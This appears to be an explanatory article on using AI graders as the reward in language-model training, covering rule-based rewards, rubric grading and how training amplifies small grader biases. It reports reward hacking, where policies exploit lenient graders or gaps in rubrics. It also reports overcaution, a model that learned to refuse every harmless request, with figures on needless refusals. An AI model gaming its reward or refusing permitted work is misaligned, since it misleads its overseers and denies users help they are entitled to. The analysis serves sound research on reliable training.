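# AI graders as the source of reward: reward hacking, amplified bias and the loss of human oversight

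## Replacing human labels with an AI grader

An AI grader is a language model that scores another language model's answers. To build a chatbot or other assistant, developers first train a language model to predict text in a very large body of writing, then train it further to answer people well. The further training needs a measure of how good the answers are. For years that measure came from human labels, with people reading answers and rating them, ranking them or giving a yes/no verdict. Developers now often use labels or scores from an AI grader instead, a practice known as AI feedback.

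The policy is the model being trained, and the reward is the number that training is meant to increase. The person or system that sets the reward therefore shapes what the policy becomes, sometimes unintentionally.

### Training on human labels

The older method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Developers first fine-tune the model on sample conversations so that it answers questions, then collect human judgements of its answers. *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar and colleagues, 2024) describes how OpenAI did this for safety training. Annotators sampled four answers to each prompt and rated each answer from 1 to 7. For a request that the model should refuse, a brief, polite refusal earned a 7, a long-winded refusal earned less, and an answer containing the forbidden material earned a 1. Any two answers with different ratings give a comparison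 that shows which one people preferred.

People cannot rate every answer that a policy writes during training, so developers fit a reward model to the comparisons. It takes a prompt and an answer and returns a score, and the usual fitting method turns the difference between two scores into a predicted preference:

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

If answer A scores 2 and answer B scores 1, the predicted chance that people prefer A is about 73%. Fitting adjusts the reward model until its predictions match the recorded comparisons as closely as possible. Then the policy writes answers to many prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm shifts the policy toward the kinds of answers that scored well.

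So even in the classic method, a model assigns the reward, and human judgement reaches the policy only through that model's approximation of it. AI feedback changes where the judgement comes from.

Developers had practical reasons to replace human labels, which are expensive and become outdated when the safety policy changes. Annotators can also misread their instructions or fill gaps in them with their own judgement. In one experiment by Mu and colleagues, annotators ranked answers to people who had raised self-harm, and some favoured answers that gave a US suicide hotline number, which is no use to someone in another country. Correcting such problems often means paying for new labels.

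### Where the grader comes in

An AI grader can replace people at either of two points. It can label the comparisons, leaving the rest of the pipeline unchanged, so developers still fit a reward model to the labels. Or it can score the policy's answers directly during training.

Labelling takes less compute, since the grader reads a fixed set of answers once, while direct scoring needs a call to the grader for every answer the policy writes. But with direct scoring, a change to the grader's instructions takes effect immediately, and none of the instructions are lost in training a reward model. Mu and colleagues worried about this loss because the comparison data has to cover every instruction in the right proportions, or the reward model learns something other than the instructions.

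For some tasks, a program can replace both human labelers and the AI grader by checking whether a mathematical answer matches the known result or whether code passes its tests. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, recommends making a task checkable by program wherever possible. A program returns the same score every time and costs almost nothing to run, whereas a learned reward model is "an approximation the policy can find the holes in". Programs mostly can't check open-ended helpfulness, so developers use graders mainly for that.

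In 2022, DeepMind's Sparrow split good behaviour into separate rules, but people still judged the answers. Mu and colleagues report that it used more than 14,000 human-annotated conversations. Anthropic's Constitutional AI, from the same year, had a language model compare answers using broad principles, such as choosing the less harmful response. Mu and colleagues object that principles this broad leave the grader to decide what harm is. In their own method, rule-based rewards (2024), a grader checks narrow yes/no statements about an answer, and a weighted sum of the results is added to the reward. Rubrics written for a single prompt followed in 2025. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) has a language model read a question and a reference answer, then write a weighted list of criteria for that question, each marked as essential, important, optional or a pitfall. *DR Tulu* (2025) applies rubrics to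 a model that searches for sources and writes long, cited answers, and its grader scores each criterion 0, 0.5 or 1. Over those three years, people went from judging answers to writing rules, and in some systems a model now drafts the criteria too.

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) describes how to calculate a reward from a rubric. The grader decides whether an answer meets each criterion, and the reward is the weight of the satisfied criteria divided by the total weight. A criterion that describes a fault counts as satisfied when the fault is absent. In an invented example, a rubric for a question about chest pain gives 5 points for urging emergency care, 3 for listing the warning signs, and minus 2 for recommending a drug dose without enough information about the patient. An answer that urges emergency care, omits the warning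 signs and recommends no dose gets 5 + 2 out of 10, a reward of 0.7.

### From scores to a changed model

Many recent systems use such scores for training through group relative policy optimization (GRPO). The policy writes several answers to the same prompt, and GRPO subtracts the group's average score from each answer's score. If four answers score 0.7, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.3, the average is 0.5, so the first answer gets +0.2, the middle two get 0, and the last gets −0.2. The standard version also divides these differences by the standard deviation of the group's scores. Training then makes answers like the first more likely and answers like the last less likely.

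A grader's errors affect the policy only when they favour one answer over another. If the grader scores every answer 0.1 too high, the error does no damage here, because subtracting the average score removes it.

Developers often add a KL penalty, which lowers the reward as the policy moves away from the model it started as. It is named after the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. In a common form, each answer's reward falls by a constant times the natural logarithm of how many times likelier the answer has become. Suppose the constant is 0.1, and the policy now gives a certain answer one time in ten where the starting model gave it one time in a thousand. The answer is 100 times likelier, and the logarithm of 100 is about 4.6, so the penalty is 0.46. A reward of 0.9 falls to 0.44, which is worse than an answer that earns 0.5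 and is no likelier than before. The penalty limits how strongly training optimizes the reward, but it applies equally to real improvements and to tricks.

In reward hacking, the policy raises the reward without doing better at what the reward was meant to measure. This can also happen without an AI grader, as Mu and colleagues found with a reward model fitted to human labels. After the first training run, their model refused every harmless request in the evaluation set and so earned a "perfect" score on safety. Only a third of the comparisons for harmless requests had included a needless refusal as a bad answer, so the data held three times as many refusals marked as good as refusals marked as bad. As a result, the reward model scored needless refusals almost as high as helpful answers, even though safety data made up just 1% of its training data. To correct the data, the team replaced one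 of the poor answers in every example for a harmless request with a refusal from a hand-made list of about 50, then trained again.

### How common graders are now

Large laboratories routinely use AI graders. OpenAI has used rule-based rewards since the launch of GPT-4, according to its announcement of the method, *Improving Model Safety Behavior with Rule-Based Rewards*. Google's *Gemini 2.5* (2025) lists "model-based generative rewards" alongside program-checked ones in its account of reinforcement learning. For Grok 4.1, released in November 2025, xAI used its strongest reasoning models to score style, personality, helpfulness and alignment, which no program can check. Google and xAI each describe the practice in a sentence or two, without saying how much of the total reward it supplies.

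Chinese laboratories have published more. StepFun's *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) describes a grader that compares each answer with a fixed reference answer, and another that marks whether a report satisfies each point of a rubric fully, partly or not at all. StepFun also used graders on science and mathematics questions, which programs usually check. In a test over 450 training steps, the grader beat a standard answer-matching program by 2.0% on average. A grader can recognise a correct answer in an unexpected form, which a program may be too literal to accept, so graders are starting to supply rewards that used to come from programs.

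DeepSeek has gone furthest in replacing human labels. For tasks that are hard to check, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) drops the conventional reward model. The policy itself marks answers against rubrics, and reinforcement learning improves its marking alongside its answering. The company trained specialist models for various fields this way, then merged more than ten of them into the final model. DeepSeek reports "highly robust scoring" from a minimal set of human annotations, but its description of the method includes no error rate for the marking. An error rate would be useful because a model that marks its own answers can easily miss its own mistakes.

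Some developers avoid AI graders. JetBrains finished training its Mellum 2 models using only rewards that a program could check. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) explains that every prompt in the training set allowed an unambiguous check, and that a separate reward model might have added enough noise to overwhelm the signal. Only developers whose tasks all have checkable answers can take this approach.

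### OpenAI's warning

In its announcement of rule-based rewards, OpenAI warned that moving safety checks from people to AI "can reduce human oversight of AI safety" and "might amplify potential biases ..." to supply the reward. Mu and colleagues word both risks more strongly in the research paper. They write that the change reduces human supervision, not just that it can, and that it "potentially extrapolates and magnifies inherent biases in the LLMs", without limiting this risk to cases where biased models are used. Both OpenAI's announcement and the paper recommend combining the method with human feedback, and Mu and colleagues add that researchers should measure any biases that come up.

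People still write the rules and label a small test set, so it is debatable how much human oversight is lost. Amplification goes beyond copying the grader's bias, which would already be harmful. It means that the trained model shows the bias more strongly than its grader does, or more strongly than it did before training. The paper's evaluations cover unsafe content, needless refusals, refusal style and general ability. None of them tests for amplification, so when OpenAI issued its warning about amplified bias, it had reasons for concern but no measurement of the effect.

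### Random error, bias and exploitation

Not all grader mistakes affect training in the same way. Suppose a criterion requires an answer to name both a drug and its dose, and the grader flips its verdict at random one time in ten. A complete answer then passes 90% of the time and an incomplete one 10% of the time. The difference in average reward shrinks from 1 to 0.8, but complete answers still earn more on average. Over thousands of answers, the policy still moves in the right direction, only more slowly. Developers can reduce the noise by having the grader judge each answer several times and averaging the results.

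Now suppose the grader regularly accepts answers that name the drug but not the dose. This is grader bias, a systematic error in favour of some kind of answer, and grading the same answer again produces the same mistake. The policy may then exploit this bias. A policy that used to give neither piece of information can now earn full credit by naming the drug, and training gives it no reason to learn doses. Mahmoud and colleagues found that the most common source of undeserved credit in their experiments was graders giving full credit to answers that met only half of a two-part criterion.

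Their comparison of graders also provides data on bias. They had several models grade the same answers to 1,000 medical prompts and checked the verdicts against the majority vote of three leading models from different companies. GPT-5 wrongly credited a criterion in 4.4% of its judgements and wrongly denied one in 3.0%. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, a much smaller model, the figures were 37.1% and 1.0%. These are shares of all judgements, so the false-positive rate, meaning the share of failures that a grader lets through, is higher. The models graded the same answers, so the mix of good and bad answers cannot explain why GPT-5 erred about equally in both directions while Qwen3-30B-A3B almost always erred toward leniency. The three reference models can also be wrong. They match human graders about as well as human graders match one another, and the comparison would not reveal a bias common to all three.

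Random error and bias are harder to tell apart in practice than in the drug example. A grader's mistakes can look random across a thousand different answers even if it consistently misgrades those containing a certain phrase. Averaging over the thousand answers hides this pattern, but training can still amplify it, because the policy repeats whatever phrasing scored well. Exploitation can therefore grow while the grader stays the same. This happened when Mahmoud and colleagues trained against the weaker of their two graders, and the policy gradually wrote more of the answers that the grader got wrong. An error rate measured before training applies only to the answers the policy was writing at that time.

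Even when a grader makes no errors, a policy can exploit the written criteria if they are incomplete. For example, if a rubric doesn't penalise padding, the policy can pad its answers to get a higher reward. Mahmoud and colleagues count this as a flaw in the rubric, separate from any failure of the grader, and a better grader does not fix it.

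## Building a safety reward from written rules

OpenAI's rule-based rewards convert a written safety policy into a number that training can raise. People make some of the decisions in this process and models make the rest, and Mu and colleagues describe the method in enough detail to distinguish them. *Sailing by the Stars* (2025), a survey of reward methods, also uses the name "rule-based rewards" for checks of whether an answer is correct and properly formatted, a practice that spread after the success of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. In OpenAI's method, a language model does the checking.

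### From a policy to yes/no statements

People first write a content policy, which sorts requests into categories, and a behaviour policy, which sets the right kind of response for each. The example content policy from Mu and colleagues covers erotic content, hate speech, criminal advice and self-harm. A request for malware calls for a "hard refusal", meaning a brief apology and a statement that the model can't help. A person who talks of suicide should get a "soft refusal", which acknowledges their feelings and encourages them to seek help but gives no methods. Harmless requests close to the line, such as classifying a piece of hate speech, call for an ordinary answer. Mu and colleagues assume that the "relevant stakeholders" have already agreed on both policies, and don't address how to write good ones.

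A model then decides which kind of response each training request calls for. OpenAI used automatic labels for about 6,700 conversations, and these labels matter because they determine which rules are used to judge the answer. People also labelled the same requests, and agreed with 96% of the automatic labels for soft refusals, 90% for hard refusals and 85% for requests to answer. At the last rate, people would have put more than 400 of the 2,855 training requests marked "comply" in another category. These disagreements do limited damage because forbidden material counts against an answer under every label.

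Next, researchers break the behaviour policy into 21 propositions, which are yes/no statements about an answer, such as "contains a short apology", "uses language that is threatening" and "provides a complete and accurate response to the request". Mu and colleagues chose narrow statements because they had observed that language models classify one specific thing more accurately than they rate an answer against a long policy. Lilian Weng, then OpenAI's head of safety systems, argued in VentureBeat's *AI models rank their own safety in OpenAI's new alignment research* that clear instructions for human annotators end up as the same rules anyway.

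The researchers also write the rules that rank answers, and the same proposition can count differently depending on the type of response. For example, a soft refusal must encourage the user to seek professional help, but doing so is a fault in a hard refusal. The rules sort answers into five classes: ideal, acceptable but stylistically flawed, unacceptable, illogical, and containing disallowed content.

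### The grader's probabilities

For each proposition, the grader reads the request, the answer, and a prompt that describes the policy and gives a few examples. It may only reply yes or no. The researchers use the probability that the grader gives to "yes" rather than the reply itself, so a borderline apology might score 0.6. They call each of these probabilities a feature.

Five more features give the probability that the answer belongs to each of the five classes. The system multiplies the probabilities of the propositions that define each class, then scales the five results so that they add up to one. In total, the reward has 20 features for hard refusals, 23 for soft refusals and 18 for requests that the model should answer.

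People choose the grader and write its prompts. OpenAI picked a model that it had fine-tuned for helpfulness but not for safety, because it labelled disallowed content more precisely. OpenAI describes the grader as a fixed model, so it does not learn from its mistakes while the policy trains against it.

To tune the prompts, the researchers had models write a varied set of answers, then labelled every proposition for 518 of them by hand. This gold set had 268 answers to requests that the model should answer, 132 to requests for hard refusal and 118 to requests for soft refusal. The researchers ran the grader on the set, studied its mistakes, reworded the prompt and repeated the process, often several times for one proposition. The 518 answers are the only human-labelled data that the method adds to training, but the full reward also includes a helpfulness score from a reward model trained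 on people's comparisons of ordinary, harmless answers.

### Fitting the weights

The total reward for an answer $c$ to a prompt $p$ is

$$R_{\text{tot}}(p,c) = R_{\text{rm}}(p,c) + \sum_{i=1}^{N} w_i\,\phi_i(p,c)$$

Here $R_{\text{rm}}$ is the helpfulness score, $\phi_i$ is the grader's probability for feature $i$, and $w_i$ is the weight of that feature. A positive weight rewards the feature and a negative one penalises it.

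A short calculation sets the weights from comparisons that no person has ranked. For each training request, a model writes four answers with traits that the researchers specify. When the right response is a hard refusal, one answer is a perfect refusal, two are refusals with random faults such as a lecture or an abrupt change of subject, and one contains the forbidden material. The grader, the moderation model and other automatic filters check that each answer has the intended traits, and the model tries again if an answer fails. The ranking rules then decide which answer in each pair is better.

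The fit minimises a hinge loss, which penalises every pair in which the better answer does not beat the worse one by at least 1. If $m_j(w)$ is the better answer's lead in pair $j$ under the weights $w$, meaning its total reward minus that of the worse answer, the loss over $n$ pairs is

$$\mathcal{L}(w) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} \max\bigl(0,\; 1 - m_j(w)\bigr)$$

Once a pair has the right order and a gap of 1, it adds nothing to the loss, so it no longer pushes the fit to strengthen the rules. OpenAI wanted this limit so that the helpfulness score would still govern matters such as writing style.

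The following table gives a worked example of a request for malware, with the weights in the column headings. All the numbers are invented, and the example leaves out the class features.

| Answer | Apology (+1) | Refuses (+2) | Judgemental (−2) | Disallowed (−3) | Sum from rules | Helpfulness score | Total reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: brief, polite refusal | 0.9 | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0 | 2.7 | 0.5 | 3.2 |
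| B: refusal with a lecture | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| C: working malware | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.9 | −2.7 | 2.5 | −0.2 |

On helpfulness alone, the malware answer scores highest by a wide margin. With the rules added, the answers rank A, B, C, as the policy requires. If the fit had started with a weight of −1 for disallowed content, answer C would total 2.5 − 0.9 = 1.6, which is more than B's 0.8, and the pair would contribute a loss of 1 − (0.8 − 1.6) = 1.8. With the other weights held fixed, that loss falls to zero when the weight reaches −3.

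Fitting the weights takes a couple of minutes on a laptop, and about 300 prompts per category are enough for a low error rate. Mu and colleagues also tried setting the weights by hand, from +1 for an ideal answer to −1 for disallowed content. These weights were too small to teach the model the style of refusal. Only 2.9% of its refusals had the ideal form, against 76.7% with fitted weights. With hand-set weights ten times larger, the model was about as safe as one trained on human safety data. It refused fewer harmless requests than that model, but more than the model trained with fitted weights. A developer who sets the weights, by hand or by fitting, is therefore also choosing between caution and helpfulness.

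Fitting the weights does not independently check the grader, because the grader supplies the features and helps filter the synthetic answers. If it consistently fails to recognise a certain kind of lecture, such lectures can pass as ideal refusals in the comparison data, and the weights will fit them well. Developers also use the same ideal answers to fine-tune the policy before reinforcement learning, so the mistake can reach the policy twice.

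### How a grading error moves the reward

Because the reward is a sum, the direct effect of a grading error is easy to calculate. If the grader reports $\phi_i + d$ when the right value is $\phi_i$, the reward changes by

$$w_i(\phi_i + d) - w_i\phi_i = w_i d$$

In the invented example, suppose the grader is lenient toward lectures that sound caring and gives answer B 0.3 for "judgemental" instead of 0.9. With a weight of −2, this error of −0.6 raises the reward by 1.2, from 0.8 to 2.0. The polite refusal still scores highest. Now suppose answer C wraps the malware in a story and the grader gives it 0.3 for "disallowed" instead of 0.9. The same error of −0.6 now adds 1.8, which raises the malware answer's reward to 1.6, above the lecturing refusal's original 0.8.

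An auditor therefore needs to know the weights as well as the error rates. A small error on a heavily weighted proposition can do more harm than a large error on a lightly weighted one. An error in one proposition also changes the probability of each class that depends on it, so the full change in the reward is $w_i d$ plus the change in each affected class feature times that feature's weight.

OpenAI used proximal policy optimization (PPO) for reinforcement learning. PPO is older than GRPO and, like it, makes high-scoring answers more likely. If the grader scores caring lectures too leniently, training rewards the policy for writing more of them and can amplify the original error.

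### Rules against human safety data

Mu and colleagues compared three versions of a large model. They trained the helpful-only version on helpfulness data with no safety data. For the human-data version, they added answers that annotators had rated from 1 to 7 and ideal answers that they had chosen or written. These annotators knew the policies and had labelled similar requests for several months. The rule-trained version used the synthetic ideal answers and the rule-based reward.

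Researchers on the team then judged answers from all three models, with the names hidden and the order shuffled. By their own labels, the test set had 283 requests that a model should answer and 70 that called for a hard refusal. They measured how often an answer was free of disallowed content and how often a model answered a harmless request. The F1 score is the harmonic mean of these two percentages, $2ab/(a+b)$, which is low if either one is low. The last column gives the F1 score from a separate automatic evaluation on other requests.

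| Version | Free of disallowed content | Harmless requests answered | F1, human evaluation | F1, automatic evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful-only | 93.6% | 98.1% | 95.8% | 92.1% |
| Human safety data | 100.0% | 84.7% | 91.7% | 91.1% |
| Rules | 97.3% | 97.0% | 97.1% | 94.4% |

The version trained with rules clearly beats the human-data version on F1. Its lead over the helpful-only version is much less certain, since the gap of 1.3 points is only about 1.2 standard errors. The helpful-only version scores close to the top despite having no safety training because F1 counts needless refusals as heavily as unsafe answers. If we count an unsafe answer as more than about 4.5 times as bad as a needless refusal, the human-data version is best on these percentages.

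The automatic evaluation may also make every version look safer than it is, because Mu and colleagues define its safety measure as a share of all answers, including answers to requests that give little opportunity for harm. The versions differ more on 790 unsafe requests from WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations. OpenAI's own moderation model judged 73.7% of the helpful-only version's answers safe, against 95.9% with rules and 99.0% with human data.

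The first training run on human data produced the model described earlier that refused every harmless request, because the comparisons contained too few needless refusals marked as bad. The instructions had asked annotators for diverse answers without setting what share of harmless requests should come with a refusal. Nobody noticed the problem until reinforcement learning had finished. The human-data version in the table comes from a second run on corrected data, and it still refused about 15% of harmless requests.

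Mu and colleagues argue that rule-based rewards avoid this problem because the reward penalises a needless refusal whenever the policy writes one. Their argument holds for the labels, but the mix of requests still has to be right. When they changed the ratio of requests the model should refuse to requests it should answer, the balance between safety and over-refusal shifted. The model's soft refusals also had poor style until they increased the requests calling for soft refusals from about a quarter as many as the requests to answer to roughly as many.

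In the experiment, a good grader with carefully tuned prompts came closer to the researchers' policy than this particular set of human ratings did. This does not show that people judge answers worse than a model does, because the versions also differed in other ways. The human ratings were used to train a reward model, while the grader's scores went straight into the reward. To separate the effect of this difference from the effect of who judged the answers, the team could have also trained a reward model on the grader's verdicts, but it did not. The versions also learned from different example answers, and the human-data version used people's labels for the kind of response to each request, while the rule-trained version used automatic labels.

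The evaluators were researchers on the team that developed the method, and the test measured agreement with a policy they knew extremely well. The model names were hidden, but the evaluators may still have been able to tell the models apart. In the published samples, the rule-trained model and the human-data model each refuse two different requests with their own stock sentence, which for the rule-trained model is "My apologies, but I cannot help with that request".

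Human labels were also useful in combination with rules. When Mu and colleagues added the rule-based reward to the reward model trained on human safety data, needless refusals fell by 16 percentage points. They also tested cutting the human safety data to 518 answers, the size of the gold set. The resulting model did slightly worse on both safety and needless refusals than the models trained with rules or the full human data. They call this only a rough estimate because different people had labelled the two sets. Still, it suggests that a few hundred labels are more useful for tuning a grader than for training a reward model, which has to learn everything about when to refuse from those labels.

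### What a weaker grader does to refusals

Mu and colleagues also tested graders of four sizes. The largest was about the size of GPT-4, and the others were trained with roughly 0.5%, 0.1% and 0.001% of its compute. Accuracy is the average across the 21 propositions on the gold set. The error columns give the share of synthetic comparisons in which a flawed answer scored above the ideal one.

| Grader | Mean accuracy | Ranking errors, hard refusals | Ranking errors, harmless requests |
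|---|---|---|---|
| Largest | 93.6% | 0.3% | 1.5% |
| Medium | 74.8% | 0.6% | 5.4% |
| Small | 68.1% | 0.9% | 17.3% |
| Smallest | 43.8% | 5.2% | 32.7% |

The researchers had tuned the prompts on the same gold set, so accuracy on new answers is probably lower. Accuracy was also below the average on whether an answer fully complied with the request, a central question for a safety reward. Even the largest grader got this right only 82.9% of the time.

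The smallest grader did worse than a coin toss, perhaps because it gave nearly the same answer every time. It was right about threatening language 2.9% of the time, while the small grader was right 97.6% of the time. These figures add up to about 100%, as they would if threats were rare in the test set and one grader almost always answered yes while the other almost always answered no. The scores for disallowed content, 7.4% and 92.5%, follow the same pattern. If this explanation is correct, a grader could score about 92.5% on disallowed content without detecting any of it, and the largest grader's 96.9% is less impressive than it seems. When a fault is rare, an auditor needs to know how many of the faulty answers the grader caught as well as its accuracy.

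The team then trained a medium-sized policy against each grader. Safety stayed about constant, but policies trained with weaker graders refused more harmless requests. This fits the ranking errors, which fell mostly on harmless requests. Besides making training noisier, a weak grader pushed the policy toward refusal.

The style of hard refusals was good with the smallest grader, worse with the middle sizes and good again with the largest. Mu and colleagues suggest that a very weak grader mainly encourages refusing, so the policy learns to refuse well, while with a somewhat better grader it learns to refuse less often but doesn't learn good style. Anyone who checked only whether refusals were polite and brief could therefore have approved the smallest grader, which was the worst of the four.

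### Marking with the training propositions

The automatic evaluation reuses the propositions that supplied the reward, but with different prompts, and it turns each probability into a yes or no instead of applying the fitted weights. Mu and colleagues acknowledge that "there may still be correlated errors". If the grader misses caring lectures in training, the policy can learn to write them, and the evaluation will miss them too, so the model's score rises as the fault gets worse. Most of their smaller experiments, including the comparison of grader sizes, rely on this automatic evaluation. The largest grader marked all the results, which may have favoured the policy trained with it.

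Their main precautions were to report the grader's accuracy on the gold set and to bring in other judges. The human evaluation offers some reassurance. If shared errors had greatly inflated the rule-trained model's automatic score, its lead should have been larger in the automatic evaluation than in the human one. Its automatic lead over the human-data version was smaller, at 3.3 points against 5.4, but its automatic lead over the helpful-only version was larger, at 2.3 against 1.3. The two evaluations used different requests, so these comparisons are only rough.

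The WildChat test gives more cause for caution, because three automatic judges marked answers to the same requests and differed widely on how much the rules helped. Judged by the propositions used in training, the rule-trained model was safe 26.7 percentage points more often than the helpful-only model. OpenAI's moderation model put the gap at 22.2 points, and Llama Guard 2, a safety classifier from Meta, put it at 9.5. All three rated the rule-trained model safer than the helpful-only model, and the human-data version safest. The judge that had helped to train the model reported a much larger improvement than Meta's classifier did. Shared error need not explain the whole difference, because the judges may define unsafe content differently.

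### Later safety rewards

OpenAI has since changed how it combines safety and helpfulness. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, describe a method that the company used for GPT-5. Sorting requests into those to answer and those to refuse had proved brittle. An earlier OpenAI model, o3, gave full instructions for igniting a pyrotechnic charge when the question sounded technical, then refused when a user asked for the same details more bluntly. The new method scores the answer's safety, $s$, and its helpfulness, $h$, each from 0 to 1, and multiplies them:

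$$r = h \cdot s$$

Multiplying the helpfulness and safety scores gives no reward to an answer that scores zero for safety, however helpful it is, whereas adding them lets a high enough helpfulness score outweigh a safety penalty. Multiplication also scales errors in the safety score by helpfulness, so an error of $d$ changes the reward by $h \cdot d$, where $h$ is the helpfulness score. A safety score that is 0.3 too high adds 0.27 to the reward of an answer with a helpfulness score of 0.9, but only 0.06 to one with a score of 0.2. The reward is therefore most sensitive to safety errors on the most helpful answers, including detailed answers to dangerous questions.

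OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) still measures both kinds of failure, using the rate of safe answers as the main measure for difficult requests and testing separately for needless refusals. The company cautions that its policies and graders change over time, so scores from earlier reports may not be comparable. A safety score can rise because the model has improved or because the grader has changed, and only testing the old and new models with the same grader can show which happened.

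Models have also taken over more of the rule-writing. *SAVeR²* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a weighted safety reward for models that reason in writing before they answer. Its four parts measure whether the reasoning assesses the danger of the request, whether the whole response avoids harmful content, whether the reasoning and answer agree, and whether the answer offers useful advice. The researchers chose these goals, and a language model gives the scores. A different language model writes guidelines for individual prompts in advance, such as a list of the harmful content that might appear in a response. The researchers separated the two models partly to reduce bias in the scoring, but this will not help with a bias that both models share.

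## Why training enlarges a small grader bias

If a grader consistently overrates some kind of answer, even slightly, the trained model can end up giving that kind of answer most of the time. A short calculation shows how large this effect is and when a biased grader does not cause it.

### What a score contains

Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, treat a grader's score as a sum. For an answer $y$,

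$$r(y) = q(y) + b(y) + \varepsilon$$

Here $q(y)$ is the answer's true quality, $b(y)$ is the grader's bias toward or against features of the answer, and $\varepsilon$ is noise. Developers normally see only their total.

Some noise changes when the grader marks the same answer again. In GRPO, according to *Multi-Stakeholder LLM Alignment* (2026), an answer's measured gap from the group average is its true gap, plus its own error, minus the group's average error. If the errors are independent and normally distributed, with the same spread as true quality, an answer that is one standard deviation better than the average of its group of eight scores below average about 14% of the time. Such mistakes mostly slow training down.

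Other noise is fixed for each answer, so the error is the same every time the answer is graded. Selecting for high scores then partly selects for favourable errors. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) shows that if quality and noise are independent and normally distributed, the share of a high score's advantage that reflects quality is the variance of quality divided by the total variance. If the two variances are equal, answers that score 2 points above average are on average only 1 point better, so quality still rises, but by less than the score.

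Bias is more dangerous because the policy can learn to produce the favoured feature and collect the bonus on almost any prompt.

### How reward changes the mix of answers

Take a single prompt, and let $\pi_0(y)$ be the probability that the starting model gives answer $y$. Training with a KL penalty looks for the policy $\pi$ with the highest value of

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r(y)] - \frac{1}{\beta}\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0)$$

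The first term is the average reward and the second is the KL penalty. The number $\beta$ is the strength of the optimization. It is the reciprocal of the constant in the KL penalty, so a constant of 0.1 means a strength of 10.

At the best policy, every answer has the same reward left after its penalty. If one answer had more left than another, shifting a little probability toward it would raise the total. So $r(y) - \frac{1}{\beta}\ln\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}$ is the same number for every answer, and solving for $\pi$ gives

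$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{\pi_0(y)\,e^{\beta r(y)}}{Z}$$

$Z$ is the average of $e^{\beta r(y)}$ over the starting model's answers, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to one. The formula multiplies each answer's starting probability by a weight that grows exponentially with the answer's reward.

Now suppose that 10% of the starting model's answers contain a stock phrase, that the phrase earns an undeserved bonus $b$, and that the answers otherwise earn the same reward. Answers with the phrase have $e^{\beta b}$ times the weight of the others, so a starting share of $p$ becomes

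$$p' = \frac{p\,e^{\beta b}}{p\,e^{\beta b} + 1 - p}$$

With a strength of 10 and a bonus of 0.1, $\beta b$ is 1 and the weight is 2.72. The new share is 0.272 / (0.272 + 0.9), or 23%. With a bonus of 0.3, $\beta b$ is 3 and the share reaches 69%. The chest-pain rubric described earlier gives the same 0.3 for listing the warning signs.

Only the product of optimization strength and bonus matters, so cutting the KL penalty to a third has the same effect as tripling the bonus. Measuring the grader's bias is therefore not enough to predict how biased the trained model will be.

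The same thing happens when a grader labels comparisons and developers fit a reward model to them. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) gives an example about people whose judgement shifts under stressful working conditions. If a rater's chance of preferring one answer to another moves from 50% to 53%, the fitted reward gap is about 0.12. Training multiplies the odds between the two answers by $e^{0.12\beta}$, where $\beta$ is the strength of training. When $\beta$ is 10, this factor is 3.3, and a policy that previously gave both answers equally often would give the favoured one 77% of the time. The shift is hypothetical, but the calculation is the same for labels from an AI grader.

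### The covariance theorem

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, prove a general version of this result. Let $g(y)$ measure any behaviour, for example by being 1 if the answer contains the stock phrase and 0 if it doesn't. Then

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[g] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[g] = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_0}\bigl(g,\; e^{\beta r}\bigr)}{Z}$$

The left side is the change in how common the behaviour is. The covariance on the right is positive when, among the starting model's answers, those that show the behaviour have higher weights on average than those that don't. Since $Z$ is always positive, the behaviour becomes more common exactly when this covariance is positive.

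The proof starts from the average of $g$ under the new policy, which is the starting model's average of $g \cdot e^{\beta r}$ divided by $Z$. Subtracting the starting model's average of $g$ leaves the covariance of $g$ and $e^{\beta r}$ under the starting model, divided by $Z$.

For a yes/no behaviour, the change is

$$\frac{p(1-p)\,(m_1 - m_0)}{Z}$$

where $m_1$ is the average weight of the answers that show the behaviour and $m_0$ is the average weight of the rest. In the stock-phrase example with $\beta b = 1$, this is 0.1 × 0.9 × 1.72 / 1.17, or 0.13, which takes the share from 10% to 23%.

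Shapira and colleagues developed the theorem to explain sycophancy, the tendency of models to agree with a user's mistaken beliefs. Part of their theory traces sycophancy to people preferring the more agreeable of two answers. The optimization step, however, starts from a fixed reward, and its proof does not depend on how that reward was produced. It therefore applies equally to rewards from a reward model, an AI grader, a weighted sum of rules or a program.

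Shapira and colleagues suggest that their results support AI feedback and explicit rules, which could avoid the biases of human annotators. An AI grader may lack some of those biases, but training amplifies whatever biases it has in the same way. The theorem describes an ideal policy that real training only approximates, so what trained models pick up from their graders has to be measured separately.

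The theorem also assumes a fixed grader, like the one in OpenAI's rule-based rewards, so it doesn't directly cover DeepSeek-V4, whose grading changes during training. If a fixed grader gives different scores to the same answer, $r$ is the average score.

### When a bias does not grow

The factor $p(1-p)$ is zero if the starting model never shows the behaviour, because there is nothing to reward, or always shows it, because there is no alternative to move away from. The table below shows how much the starting share matters, all else being equal. The last column is for best-of-16 selection, in which the model writes 16 answers and the grader picks the highest-scoring one.

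| Share before | After, $\beta b = 1$ | After, $\beta b = 3$ | After best-of-16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.1% | 0.3% | 2% | 1.6% |
| 1% | 2.7% | 17% | 15% |
| 10% | 23% | 69% | 81% |
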